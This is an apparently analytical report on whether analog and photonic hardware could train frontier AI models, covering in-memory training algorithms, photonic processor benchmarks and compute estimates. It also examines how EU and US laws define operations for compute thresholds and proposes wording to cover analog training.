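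Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* that later versions deal with other faults. The original algorithm needs around 1,000 steps per device. Version 2 needs only tens, because it adds up the readings from A in a digital table and sends a pulse to C only when a total passes a threshold. This filters out much of the noise. The method in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) also reduces the number of steps needed, but does so with several arrays that successively correct the remaining error.

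Version 2 is still sensitive to errors in the reference devices. If the true entry in A is −0.2 but a faulty reference adds 0.7, the controller reads +0.5, which has the wrong sign. A technique called chopping reverses the sign of the incoming gradients from time to time. The entry then becomes +0.2 and the reading +0.9, which the controller reverses to −0.9. Adding the two readings cancels the fault and gives −0.4, twice the true value.

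Chopping slows learning when the fault is large. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* therefore introduced AGAD (analog gradient accumulation with dynamic reference), which replaces the fixed reference with a digitally calculated running average of A's recent readings. These improvements bring back some of the digital work that the parallel update was meant to avoid. A controller running AGAD keeps a table with an entry for every weight and regularly reads the accumulated gradients, so training leaves more of a digital record than it would on the bare crossbar.

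### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation obtains gradients without a separate backward computation. It relies on a network of resistors settling into the state that loses the least power as heat for the voltages applied to it. Real designs add non-linear components, for which a similar principle holds. The circuit first settles with only the inputs applied, which produces its output. A weak current then nudges the output toward the right answer, and the circuit settles again. The gradient for each resistor is calculated from the change in the voltage across it between the two settled states.

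Two resistors are enough to show this. Connect them in series between a 4-volt source and ground, each with a conductance of 1, and take the point between them as the output. It settles at 2 volts. Suppose the target is 3 volts and the nudge is a current of β = 0.01 times the remaining gap. The output rises to about 2.005 volts, so the voltage across the upper resistor falls from 2 to 1.995 and the voltage across the lower one rises from 2 to 2.005. The gradient for each conductance is approximately

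(U² after the nudge − U² before it) / 2β,

where U is the voltage across the resistor. This gives about −1 for the upper resistor and +1 for the lower, which are also the values that calculus gives. The upper conductance should therefore go up and the lower one down.

The error still travels back toward the inputs as the nudge spreads through the circuit, along the same resistors that carried the signal forward. According to *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), this is the main advantage, since backpropagation on crossbars typically needs a different circuit configuration for each direction. Unlike perturbation training, the method uses no random noise, as *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) notes, so an ideal circuit gives the whole gradient from one pair of states.

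However, the circuit has to settle twice for every example, and the hardware has to store the first set of voltages for comparison. *Lock-in EP* (Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp, 2026) derives a version for networks of oscillators that has no separate forward and backward sweeps and could eventually run on analog hardware. Renaudineau and colleagues cite two physical experiments that tested the general idea on memristor arrays, using a related rule that is also based on the difference between two states.

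### Simulated training and physical training

Reports of analog AI chips are often about inference. Falcone and colleagues note that recent demonstrations have mostly run networks that were trained digitally. The training compute of such a network is easy to count. Reports of analog training need equally careful reading, because many researchers fabricate and measure a few devices, then train a network of simulated copies.

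Falcone and colleagues combined their 32 memristors with a fitted model to simulate a network of 235,000 weights, which reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST with AGAD, against 98.3 per cent for conventional training. *An Emerging NVM-Based On-Chip Training Architecture with Non-Ideality Mitigation* (2026) likewise combines fabricated transistors with a fitted model, and *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* simulates a network of 203,264 devices. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) uses the term "hardware-in-the-loop" for a software model of a 64 by 10 array, which peaked at 97.5 per cent accuracy on digits reduced to 8 by 8 pixels.

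Experiments that changed physical weights during training are much smaller. In *Hardware implementation of backpropagation using progressive gradient descent for in situ training* (2024), Van Doremaele, Stevens and colleagues ran both the backward pass and the weight update in hardware. Renaudineau and colleagues trained far more devices but left more of the work to a computer. Lee and colleagues ran AGAD on a fabricated array for the first time.

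| Experiment | Physical array | Task | Result | Done digitally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Doremaele and colleagues | 6 weights in two layers | XOR, 80 points | 100 per cent | Output activation, error, control |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, one layer | 128 weights | Four species of bear | 69.5 per cent | Image features, gradients |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, two layers | Up to 4,032 weights (8,064 devices) | Four species of bear | 89.5 to 90.0 per cent | Image features, multiplications, gradients |
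| Lee and colleagues | Memristor array with four transistors per device | Reproducing known weights | Loss of 0.005 | Gradient totals, reference |

In the Eindhoven experiment by van Doremaele and colleagues, a transistor at each weight multiplies the forward signal by the error signal as both arrive. The layers update one after another, starting from the output, so the hardware does not have to store gradients. The network reached a perfect score from one set of starting weights but got stuck at 75 per cent from another.

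Lee and colleagues tested whether AGAD could bring the array to a set of known weights. This is a necessary step toward training a network, but much easier than training one. They used four transistors per device to prevent a pulse on one wire from disturbing neighbouring devices, which takes about four times the area.

In the bear experiment, a conventional, already trained network reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristors learned only the final classification. Renaudineau and colleagues compared backpropagation with two methods that need no backward pass. In one, Forward-Forward, each layer learns by itself to respond strongly to an image with its correct label and weakly to the same image with a wrong one. The three methods did equally well within the margin of error. The same two-layer network reached 93.8 per cent accuracy in software.

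For the two-layer networks, a computer read the conductances and did the multiplications to save time, but every weight change happened in a physical device. One training run still took six and a half hours, mainly because the laboratory instruments addressed the devices one at a time. A simulation of the same run took 11 seconds on an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, an ordinary gaming GPU.

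## How far the hardware is from a frontier training run

No analog or photonic machine is close to training a large language model. The XOR network that Ren and colleagues trained with light had 48 weights and went through 200 samples 80 times. At six operations per weight per sample, that is equivalent to about 4.6 million digital operations, which one NVIDIA H100 can perform in five billionths of a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as large. Companies have built much bigger photonic processors, but Lightmatter, the US company behind the leading example, has demonstrated it running neural networks, not training them.

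### The size of a frontier run

The New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, up from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). That is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which had been the highest published figure. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the newspaper may count calculations differently from Epoch AI.

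Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as quoted in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. He guesses that the company's Opus 4 models each took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute, half his earlier estimate, and that its next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

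A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 US reporting threshold, is modest for a frontier model. Leading developers have far more hardware than such a run requires. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter described its photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025. The processor has six chips in one package, with photonic cores stacked against electronic control chips. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* lists one million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

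Lightmatter's processor has four cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 by 128 table of weights (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). With 65,536 weight cells in total, the quoted speed is one billion operations per cell per second. If Lightmatter counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, as GPU makers do, each cell completes 500 million of them per second. If it counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation, the processor is twice as fast by the GPU convention, and a training run would need half as many processors as the comparison below suggests.

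Analog signals cover a narrow range of values, whereas the numbers in a neural network vary widely. The processor therefore uses adaptive block floating point, in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. For example, dividing a block of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005 by its largest value gives 1, 0.5 and −0.25, which fill the analog range well. The photonic core calculates with these scaled values, and a digital circuit then multiplies the result by 0.02.

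The processor also amplifies its analog results before the converters read them. A converter that distinguishes only whole steps reads a signal of 0.3 as 0. Amplifying the signal eight times raises it to 2.4, which the converter reads as 2, and dividing by eight gives 0.25. But amplification may push the largest signals beyond the converter's range.

With these techniques, the processor ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a reinforcement-learning algorithm for Atari games. Its accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital computers, even though the models were not retrained to suit the hardware. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but Lightmatter describes "executing" these models and mentions no backward pass or weight update on the processor. The results are good evidence that photonic multiplication is accurate enough to run standard networks, but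 much weaker evidence about training, which demands more precision.

### The same run on light and on GPUs

A machine that has to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs a speed of

10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Dividing this by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips needed if they all run at full speed throughout. The table compares Lightmatter's processor with NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200. All three speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

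| | Lightmatter processor | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 65.5 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Power (watts) | 79.6 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Energy per operation (picojoules) | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Chips or packages for the run | 177,000 | 11,700 | 5,100 |
| Total power (megawatts) | 14 | 8 | 5 |

The photonic run would take fifteen times as many processors as a run on H100s and 1.7 times the power, so its electricity use would not make it easier to hide. It would use nearly three times the power of a run on B200s. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still take 17,700 photonic processors running for 100 days.

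At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the run needs about 29,000 H100s, close to Nesov's guess for Opus 4, or 442,000 photonic processors. The comparison also favours the photonic hardware, because the 14 megawatts exclude the power used by host processors. Lightmatter's servers combine up to eight photonic processors with two Intel host processors, so even at full speed the run would need about 22,000 servers with 44,000 host processors. The calculation also assumes that the photonic processors could do all the arithmetic of training, which nobody has demonstrated.

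### A simulation of complete systems

*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations of three families of photonic processor. The simulations ran under identical conditions and included the energy used by converters, memory and lasers. Each simulated system had eight cores of 8 by 8 cells, used 12 colours of light and 8-bit numbers, and ran at 5 billion cycles per second.

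The simulation ran each design on two tasks of about 2.1 million multiply-accumulates each. The first task multiplied data by a fixed table of weights. The second was part of attention, where both factors depend on the text and so change constantly.

Systems built from meshes of interferometers could not do the attention task. Before a new matrix can be loaded into a mesh, a computer must convert it into interferometer settings, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix on an ordinary processor, or 7.5 million cycles of the simulated chip. Microring systems could do both tasks, but converters, data movement and control used much of their energy.

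The third family, a crossbar with fast modulators for both factors, did best. It was competitive with NVIDIA's A100 on energy efficiency and speed per unit of chip area combined, and it was more energy-efficient than even the B200.

The simulated crossbar does not bring a training run much closer. In theory, it reaches 61 trillion 8-bit operations per second (8 cores × 64 cells × 12 colours × 5 billion cycles × 2), so 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 190,000 such systems. The tasks represent small pieces of inference, with only four inputs at a time, and the GPU figures are manufacturers' peak speeds. Larger batches could help photonics, because the chip could use each set of weights more often before replacing it. But a simulation of this kind cannot establish whether the gradients would be accurate enough.

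### Converters and precision

In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, turning electronic numbers into light consumed more energy than the lasers or data movement. Bigger cores use less of this conversion energy per multiply-accumulate. An 8 by 8 core needs 16 conversions for 64 multiply-accumulates, or one for every four, while a 128 by 128 core needs only one for every 64.

Precision works in the opposite direction. In the simulation's energy model, a converter's power is proportional to

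2ᵇ × f,

where b is the number of bits and f the number of conversions per second. Each extra bit doubles the power, so moving from 8 to 12 bits multiplies it by 16. Zhu and colleagues call this the "precision wall". The trend toward 4-bit arithmetic in AI is good news for photonics, as Lightmatter points out, but it is most advanced in inference.

Training tolerates less error because errors accumulate in the weights. Suppose an 8-bit cell covers the range from −1 to 1 in 256 steps of about 0.008. An update of 0.0001 is too small to move the weight to the next step. If the system rounds after every update, a thousand such updates in the same direction have no effect, although together they should change the weight by 0.1. Keeping a more precise copy of each weight in digital memory solves this problem but requires more memory and more conversions. Random noise in the gradients does less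 damage than a persistent error in one direction, because much of the noise cancels out over a large batch.

Temperature causes errors of this kind. To keep its results accurate, Lightmatter had to stabilise each of its roughly one million photonic components with dedicated circuits. In a frontier run, those circuits would have to work for months across many thousands of packages.

### Light, space and memory

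Every component absorbs or scatters some light, and the laser has to make up for it. Suppose each interferometer in a mesh loses 0.1 decibels, or about 2 per cent. After 128 of them in a row, the loss is 12.8 decibels, and the laser must be 19 times as powerful as in a lossless mesh. Enlarging a core makes better use of its converters, but the extra laser power may offset part of that gain. Each additional bit of precision also doubles the required laser power.

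Photonic components are also large, because light of a given wavelength cannot be confined to structures as small as a transistor. Each of Lightmatter's cores measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, according to Dumé, which works out at about 0.02 square millimetres per weight cell. At the density that Zhu and colleagues give for modern chips, two million transistors would fit in the area of one cell. They argue that component density alone is misleading, since one photonic component can process many colours of light at once. Even so, Lightmatter's four cores cover about 1,400 square millimetres, while the H100 chip covers 814 and is fifteen times as fast.

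Together, the 177,000 processors in the table have enough cells to hold 11.6 billion weights, less than 1 per cent of the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system would have to keep the rest in electronic memory and repeatedly load weights into the cells. Phase-change materials can hold a weight in an optical component without power, but they take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to reprogram and wear out with rewriting. Zhu and colleagues consider this a concern for training in particular. Thin-film lithium niobate can change weights more than 40 billion times per second, but it needs a continuous electrical signal.

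One proposed compromise is to place a small capacitor beside each microring to hold its voltage. Each converter can then serve many rings in turn, so a 128 by 128 array needs 128 converters for its weights instead of 16,384. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest using the same non-linear components for the forward and backward passes on their training chip, which would halve the number of those components and the number of optical inputs. They also suggest putting the control electronics on the same chip as the optics.

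Even with faster multiplication, moving data to and from memory would still take time and energy. Lightmatter estimates that memory access and data movement use at least as much time and energy in AI workloads as computation does. If so, a processor whose arithmetic consumed no energy would at best halve total energy use.

Training also requires communication between processors. When groups of processors train copies of a model on different data, they have to combine their gradients after every batch. Slower processors increase this traffic because a training run needs more of them. Lightmatter now concentrates on this problem with Passage, an optical interconnect that links chips. Such links are a much more immediate use of photonics in AI than optical arithmetic. They present no special difficulty for compute thresholds, because a GPU that sends its results through them still performs the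 same digital operations.

### The case for faster progress

Dumé reports that members of the Lightmatter team say their architecture could grow to 512 by 512 cells on a single chip, 16 times as many cells per core as now. With four such cores and no loss of speed per cell, a package would reach about 1,050 trillion operations per second, slightly more than an H100. The company also expects large gains from using several colours of light at once. Both projections are the developer's own, come without a date or power figure, and depend on overcoming the losses and precision limits described above.

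Photonic chips have already beaten GPUs in speed on selected problems. Lightelligence's Singapore team built a processor with more than 16,000 photonic components that solves one type of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. But this speed is latency, the time taken to produce one answer, while training depends mainly on throughput, the amount of arithmetic completed over weeks. The processor also takes only ones and zeros as inputs, so its result has little bearing on computing gradients.

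Manufacturing may become easier. Both companies used standard chip-making processes, so they could use existing factories. Kong (2026) reports in *China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds* that a team led by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences has made that reduction for complex three-dimensional optical structures. This shows state-backed interest in making photonic hardware at scale, but fabricating optical structures quickly is only one part of building a processor, and Lightmatter's chip did not depend on the faster method.

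AI could shorten development more broadly. Engineers who use software to search for the best shape of an optical component may need 100 to 20,000 simulations, and Zhu and colleagues report that neural networks can run some of these simulations hundreds of times faster than conventional methods. If each simulation took ten minutes, running 10,000 one after another would take 69 days, and a 300-fold speed-up would cut this to under six hours. Automated design has also produced components that take up a small fraction of the area of manually designed ones.

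The fastest of these neural networks become less reliable as devices get larger, and the methods that remain reliable offer only about a tenfold speed-up. Designers still have to make the chips, package them and test them. AI-assisted research will probably shorten the design stage first, and it could improve GPUs at the same time.

Ashtiani and colleagues, whose chip is the best demonstration of photonic backpropagation so far, write that a general photonic processor that can compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal". They expect digital electronics to remain the main platform for neural networks. They see better prospects for photonics where the signal is already light, such as image recognition and the correction of distortions in optical fibres. Their 2025 assessment could prove too pessimistic if research speeds up, but their caution carries some weight because people who build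 such chips have an incentive to emphasise their potential.

Competing with GPUs is also harder than a single comparison suggests, because the amount of compute that new hardware must match keeps growing. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold per year, so the 16-fold gain from Lightmatter's larger cores would match about 21 months of growth.

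A legal threshold, by contrast, stays fixed until someone changes it, so photonic hardware could reach it without catching up with the frontier. Better algorithms could also make the hardware relevant by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. backslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need so little compute that unmonitored clusters could train them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He roughly guesses that an Anthropic model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still take 10²⁶ with the latest methods. That is far beyond any existing photonic system.

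A frontier run on photonic or analog hardware is a remote prospect for now. A mostly digital run that does some of its multiplications on photonic processors could come sooner, since Lightmatter's processor already accepts programs written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard AI software.

### Measurements that would show the gap closing

The most informative result would be a complete training run of a language model with at least 100 million weights on photonic hardware, compared with the same model trained on GPUs with the same data. Researchers could compare the two by pretraining loss, which Kaplan describes as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. Equal loss would be strong evidence that photonic gradients are precise enough at that scale. The developers would also need to report what share of the arithmetic was done optically, because they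 could call a run "photonic" even if digital chips did most of the arithmetic.

Energy figures should cover a whole training step, measured at the power socket, and include the lasers, converters, memory and host processors as well as the optical core. A result below the B200's 0.44 picojoules per operation would give developers an economic reason to switch, especially if the hardware could sustain it at the 16-bit precision common in training.

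Another test is to double the number of processors and measure how much faster training becomes. Training one model across several packages for weeks, without frequent pauses for recalibration, would be a bigger advance than another single-core record. After that, the clearest sign of progress would be commercial orders for tens of thousands of processors, since even a run at the European threshold would need that many at current speeds.

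## What the laws say an operation is

A developer who trained a large model partly on photonic hardware would have to decide which steps of the run count toward the legal compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds in "integer or floating-point operations", while the European Union counts only floating-point operations. Both terms come from digital computing, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether they cover analog arithmetic, so the readings below are interpretations.

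### The European definition

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk, if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10²⁵.

Point 67 of Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". These numbers are "a subset of the real numbers", which computers typically represent as a whole number with a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, 0.75 is 3 × 2⁻². One third is not in the subset, because no whole number times a power of two equals it exactly. Executive Order 14110 had already used the same definition in October 2023.

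Several words in the definition matter for analog hardware. An "assignment" stores a value, for instance by copying a result into memory. Read strictly, the definition would raise the total for every GPU run, since GPUs store numbers constantly. Engineers already don't follow it literally, because their usual count of six operations per weight per token leaves storage out.

The word "involving" is broad. When an optical chip multiplies an input by a weight and both came from digital memory, the multiplication arguably involves two floating-point numbers, even though the chip outputs the product as an electrical current.

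The phrase "subset of the real numbers" describes values, and "typically" introduces their usual representation without requiring it. On this view, 0.5 is a floating-point number whether a chip holds it as bits or as the brightness of a beam. Whole numbers qualify too, because 3 is 3 × 2⁰. This matters because converters usually output integers, which the definition doesn't mention. If a number's format determines whether it counts, rather than its value, training in 8-bit integers falls outside the European total even on an ordinary GPU.

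The total covers more than the main training run. According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble as the European Commission publishes it, it includes all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. (Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.)

So far, the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has attracted more criticism than its definition of an operation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, but the consolidated text keeps the threshold at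 10²⁵.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in that article, and related benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, which is quicker than ordinary legislation. This power does not mention the definition in Article 3, so the Commission could change the threshold more easily than what counts as an operation.

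### The American wording

Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers had already borrowed the phrase. It appears in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers foundation models (broadly trained models adaptable to many tasks) above the same threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

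The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the phrase "computational operations" and also had a cost threshold of $100 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's law. The text of the amendments, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier phrase with "integer or floating-point operations". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

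Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Unlike the European recital, they do not mention synthetic data. They also leave out the executive order's definition of a floating-point operation, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the term's meaning, probably to engineering usage.

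Two federal texts from 2026 repeat the state threshold. One is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) prepared in the US House in June. Its definition of AI includes systems developed in "physical hardware", which plainly covers a trained memristor array. Its definition of an AI model is less clear, because it refers to parameter values "calculated through a machine learning process", and a developer could argue that pulses on a wire adjust a conductance without calculating it. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so its wording could matter more than the states' if Congress passed it.

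LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Trahan among the sponsors, and that the House referred it to two committees. The bill, called the *FRONTIER Act* in the House text, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take into account advances in algorithms and hardware efficiency. Raising the threshold would help if ordinary progress brought too many harmless models above it. If analog hardware made the official count of operations too low, the threshold would need to come down or the definition of an operation would need to widen, and the bill authorises neither.

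### A current is not a number

On a literal reading, an analog multiplication doesn't count toward the legal total. Integer and floating-point formats have a fixed number of digits, so they can represent only certain values, whereas a current or a light intensity can have any value within a range. When 0.2 volts drives a device of 30 microsiemens, the current should be 6 microamperes, but noise might make it 6.02 one time and 5.97 the next. The array never holds either value as digits or executes an instruction to multiply, and it is an engineer who interprets the current as a product.

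Anyone who counts the current as an operation needs a way to distinguish arithmetic from other physical processes. Sunglasses multiply the brightness of light by the fraction they let through, as an optical attenuator does, yet nobody thinks they compute. One could distinguish the attenuator because its setting is a weight in a training run, but that test depends on the device's purpose, which the statutes do not mention in connection with operations.

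The American texts also list two kinds of operation. Courts often infer that lawmakers who list some things meant to leave out others. New York's history strengthens that inference, because its legislature replaced a broader phrase, "computational operations", with a narrower one. The change probably had nothing to do with hardware, though. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes the final version as conforming to California's definition of covered models.

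Penalties are another reason for caution. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer should be able to tell in advance whether such a law applies, and courts are reluctant to interpret its words more broadly afterwards. Legislatures can update their own laws, and California's acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and require additional legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That finding concerns less advanced models, however, and a frontier model trained on unusual hardware would be central to what SB 53 already regulates.

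### Operations as a unit of measurement

The opposing argument is that an operation is a unit of measurement, like horsepower. A rule for engines above 100 horsepower applies however the engine produces its power. Similarly, the European threshold concerns an "amount of computation", which the law measures in floating-point operations. The American phrase "quantity of computing power" also refers to an amount. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 quotes a description of FLOPs as "a measure of computational power".

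This reading also explains the word "integer" better. Developers can train partly in integer formats, and a threshold for floating-point operations alone might not have counted that work. By adding integers, the drafters of the executive order apparently tried to make the number format irrelevant. They listed the two formats in general use, and it would be odd to read a list meant to prevent gaps as excluding other formats.

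The comparison with horsepower is imperfect because one mechanical horsepower is about 746 watts whatever the engine, while there is no agreed rate for converting a beam of light into operations.

The purpose of the European threshold is easier to establish. Recital 111 calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. If an optical chip and a GPU run the same training steps and produce equally capable models, nothing in that rationale justifies treating them differently. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a practical reason for using compute. Training takes considerable planning, including the advance allocation of computing resources, so providers can notify the authorities early. A developer reserving thousands of photonic processors would have to plan at least as carefully.

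Engineering usage also supports this side. Lightmatter advertises its photonic processor's speed in 16-bit operations per second and calls the number format "adaptive block floating point". A company that advertises a chip this way would struggle to persuade a judge that the chip performs no floating-point operations.

Supporters of the purposive reading can also point out that the chips still digitise inputs, outputs and stored weights. This argument works well for the photonic systems built so far, where both factors in each multiplication start as digital numbers. It is weaker for memristor arrays trained in place, because each weight is a conductance and no digital memory has to hold a copy.

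Digitising the array's inputs and outputs also does not settle how many operations count. A forward pass through an array of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs about 2,000 conversions but does the equivalent of two million digital operations. If only the conversions counted, as "assignments", the legal total would be a thousandth of that. A court would have to accept that the multiplications themselves involve floating-point numbers to reach two million.

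### Which reading each law favours

The European text favours the purposive reading. Its definition is broad enough to cover analog multiplication of digitised values, and the EU's Court of Justice regularly interprets legislation in light of its context and purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) similarly warn against applying the definition of an AI system "mechanically". They don't address floating-point operations, though, and they say that they are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

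American courts usually give more weight to the ordinary or technical meaning of a law's words than to its purpose, which they consider mainly when the words are ambiguous. The state laws have no definition that widens "integer or floating-point operations", so the literal reading is stronger, but only slightly, because the phrase can also fairly be read as a unit.

| Text | Status | Operations counted | Reading favoured |
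|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, with a definition | Purposive |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, with no definition | Literal, by a narrow margin |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | Literal, somewhat more clearly, because the broader phrase is gone |
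| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Same as California | Literal, by a narrow margin |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Same as California | Literal, by a narrow margin |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Same as California | Nearly balanced, because its definition of AI includes physical hardware |

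One phrase in New York's law supports the opposite reading. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least "as much computing power" as would meet the threshold. That wording suggests comparing amounts of computing power, which would work well for analog hardware. The state laws also define a model weight as a "numerical parameter". If a conductance is not a number, a model stored in memristors has no weights in the legal sense, and the provisions on securing weights against theft do not apply to it. A court would probably want to avoid that result, which makes the literal reading less attractive for the threshold too.

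### Two hypothetical training runs

The choice of reading matters much more for some hardware than for others. Two hypothetical training runs, neither possible on present machines, can illustrate this. Each corresponds to 2 × 10²⁶ digital operations, which is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one.

In the hybrid run, light performs the forward pass and carries the error back. Digital chips multiply errors by signals to form the gradients, add them up and update the weights, which is probably how the Nokia Bell Labs chip divides the work. Light therefore does four of the six operations per weight per token. The digital part comes to

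2/6 × (2 × 10²⁶) ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

On the literal reading, this run is below the American threshold but well above the European one. On the purposive reading, it exceeds both. If light also formed the gradient products, as on the lithium niobate array, the controller would still have to add them, with one addition per weight per token. That leaves 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the European threshold.

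In the nearly all-analog run, memristor arrays of 1,000 by 1,000 weights perform both passes and update every weight in place. For each token, about 2,000 signals cross the edge of an array in the forward pass, 2,000 in the backward pass and 2,000 in the update. Counting each as one operation gives 6,000, against six million in the equivalent digital work. The literal total for the run is then

(2 × 10²⁶) / 1,000 = 2 × 10²³ operations.

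Activation functions and control would add to this count, but even triple the count would be below a tenth of the European threshold. Versions of the Tiki-Taka algorithm that keep a digital table of gradients would have a higher count. On the purposive reading, the run again exceeds both thresholds, but that reading is harder to justify here than for the hybrid run because the weights may never exist as digital numbers during training.

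The two readings could diverge sooner over work that needs only forward passes. Photonic processors can already run standard networks, and the European total includes the generation of synthetic data. A model with 100 billion active weights that writes 10 trillion tokens of training text performs about

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

a fifth of the European threshold. If photonic chips did this work and GPUs did the training, the literal reading would leave the fifth out. Reinforcement learning raises the same issue in all the laws, because the model has to produce many answers before training can reward the good ones. This gap is modest, but it does not depend on anyone building a chip that can compute gradients at scale.

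### Wording that would cover analog training

CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, argues that FLOP thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should treat different technologies alike. It worries that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models will make compute a poor guide to risk. The definition of an operation is a narrower problem, which a legislature could fix while keeping compute thresholds.

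Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has a simple version of this fix. It refers to "computational operations, such as integer or floating-point operations". "Such as" makes the two formats examples, so a court could no longer infer that lawmakers meant to exclude everything else. But the bill does not define "computational operation", so the sunglasses problem would remain, and even GPU developers might be unsure whether copying a number now counts.

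A more precise clause would leave the rule for digital chips alone:

> "Operation" means an integer or floating-point operation. Where hardware carries out part of the training by another physical process, it also means each addition or multiplication of two values that the process performs in place of such an operation.

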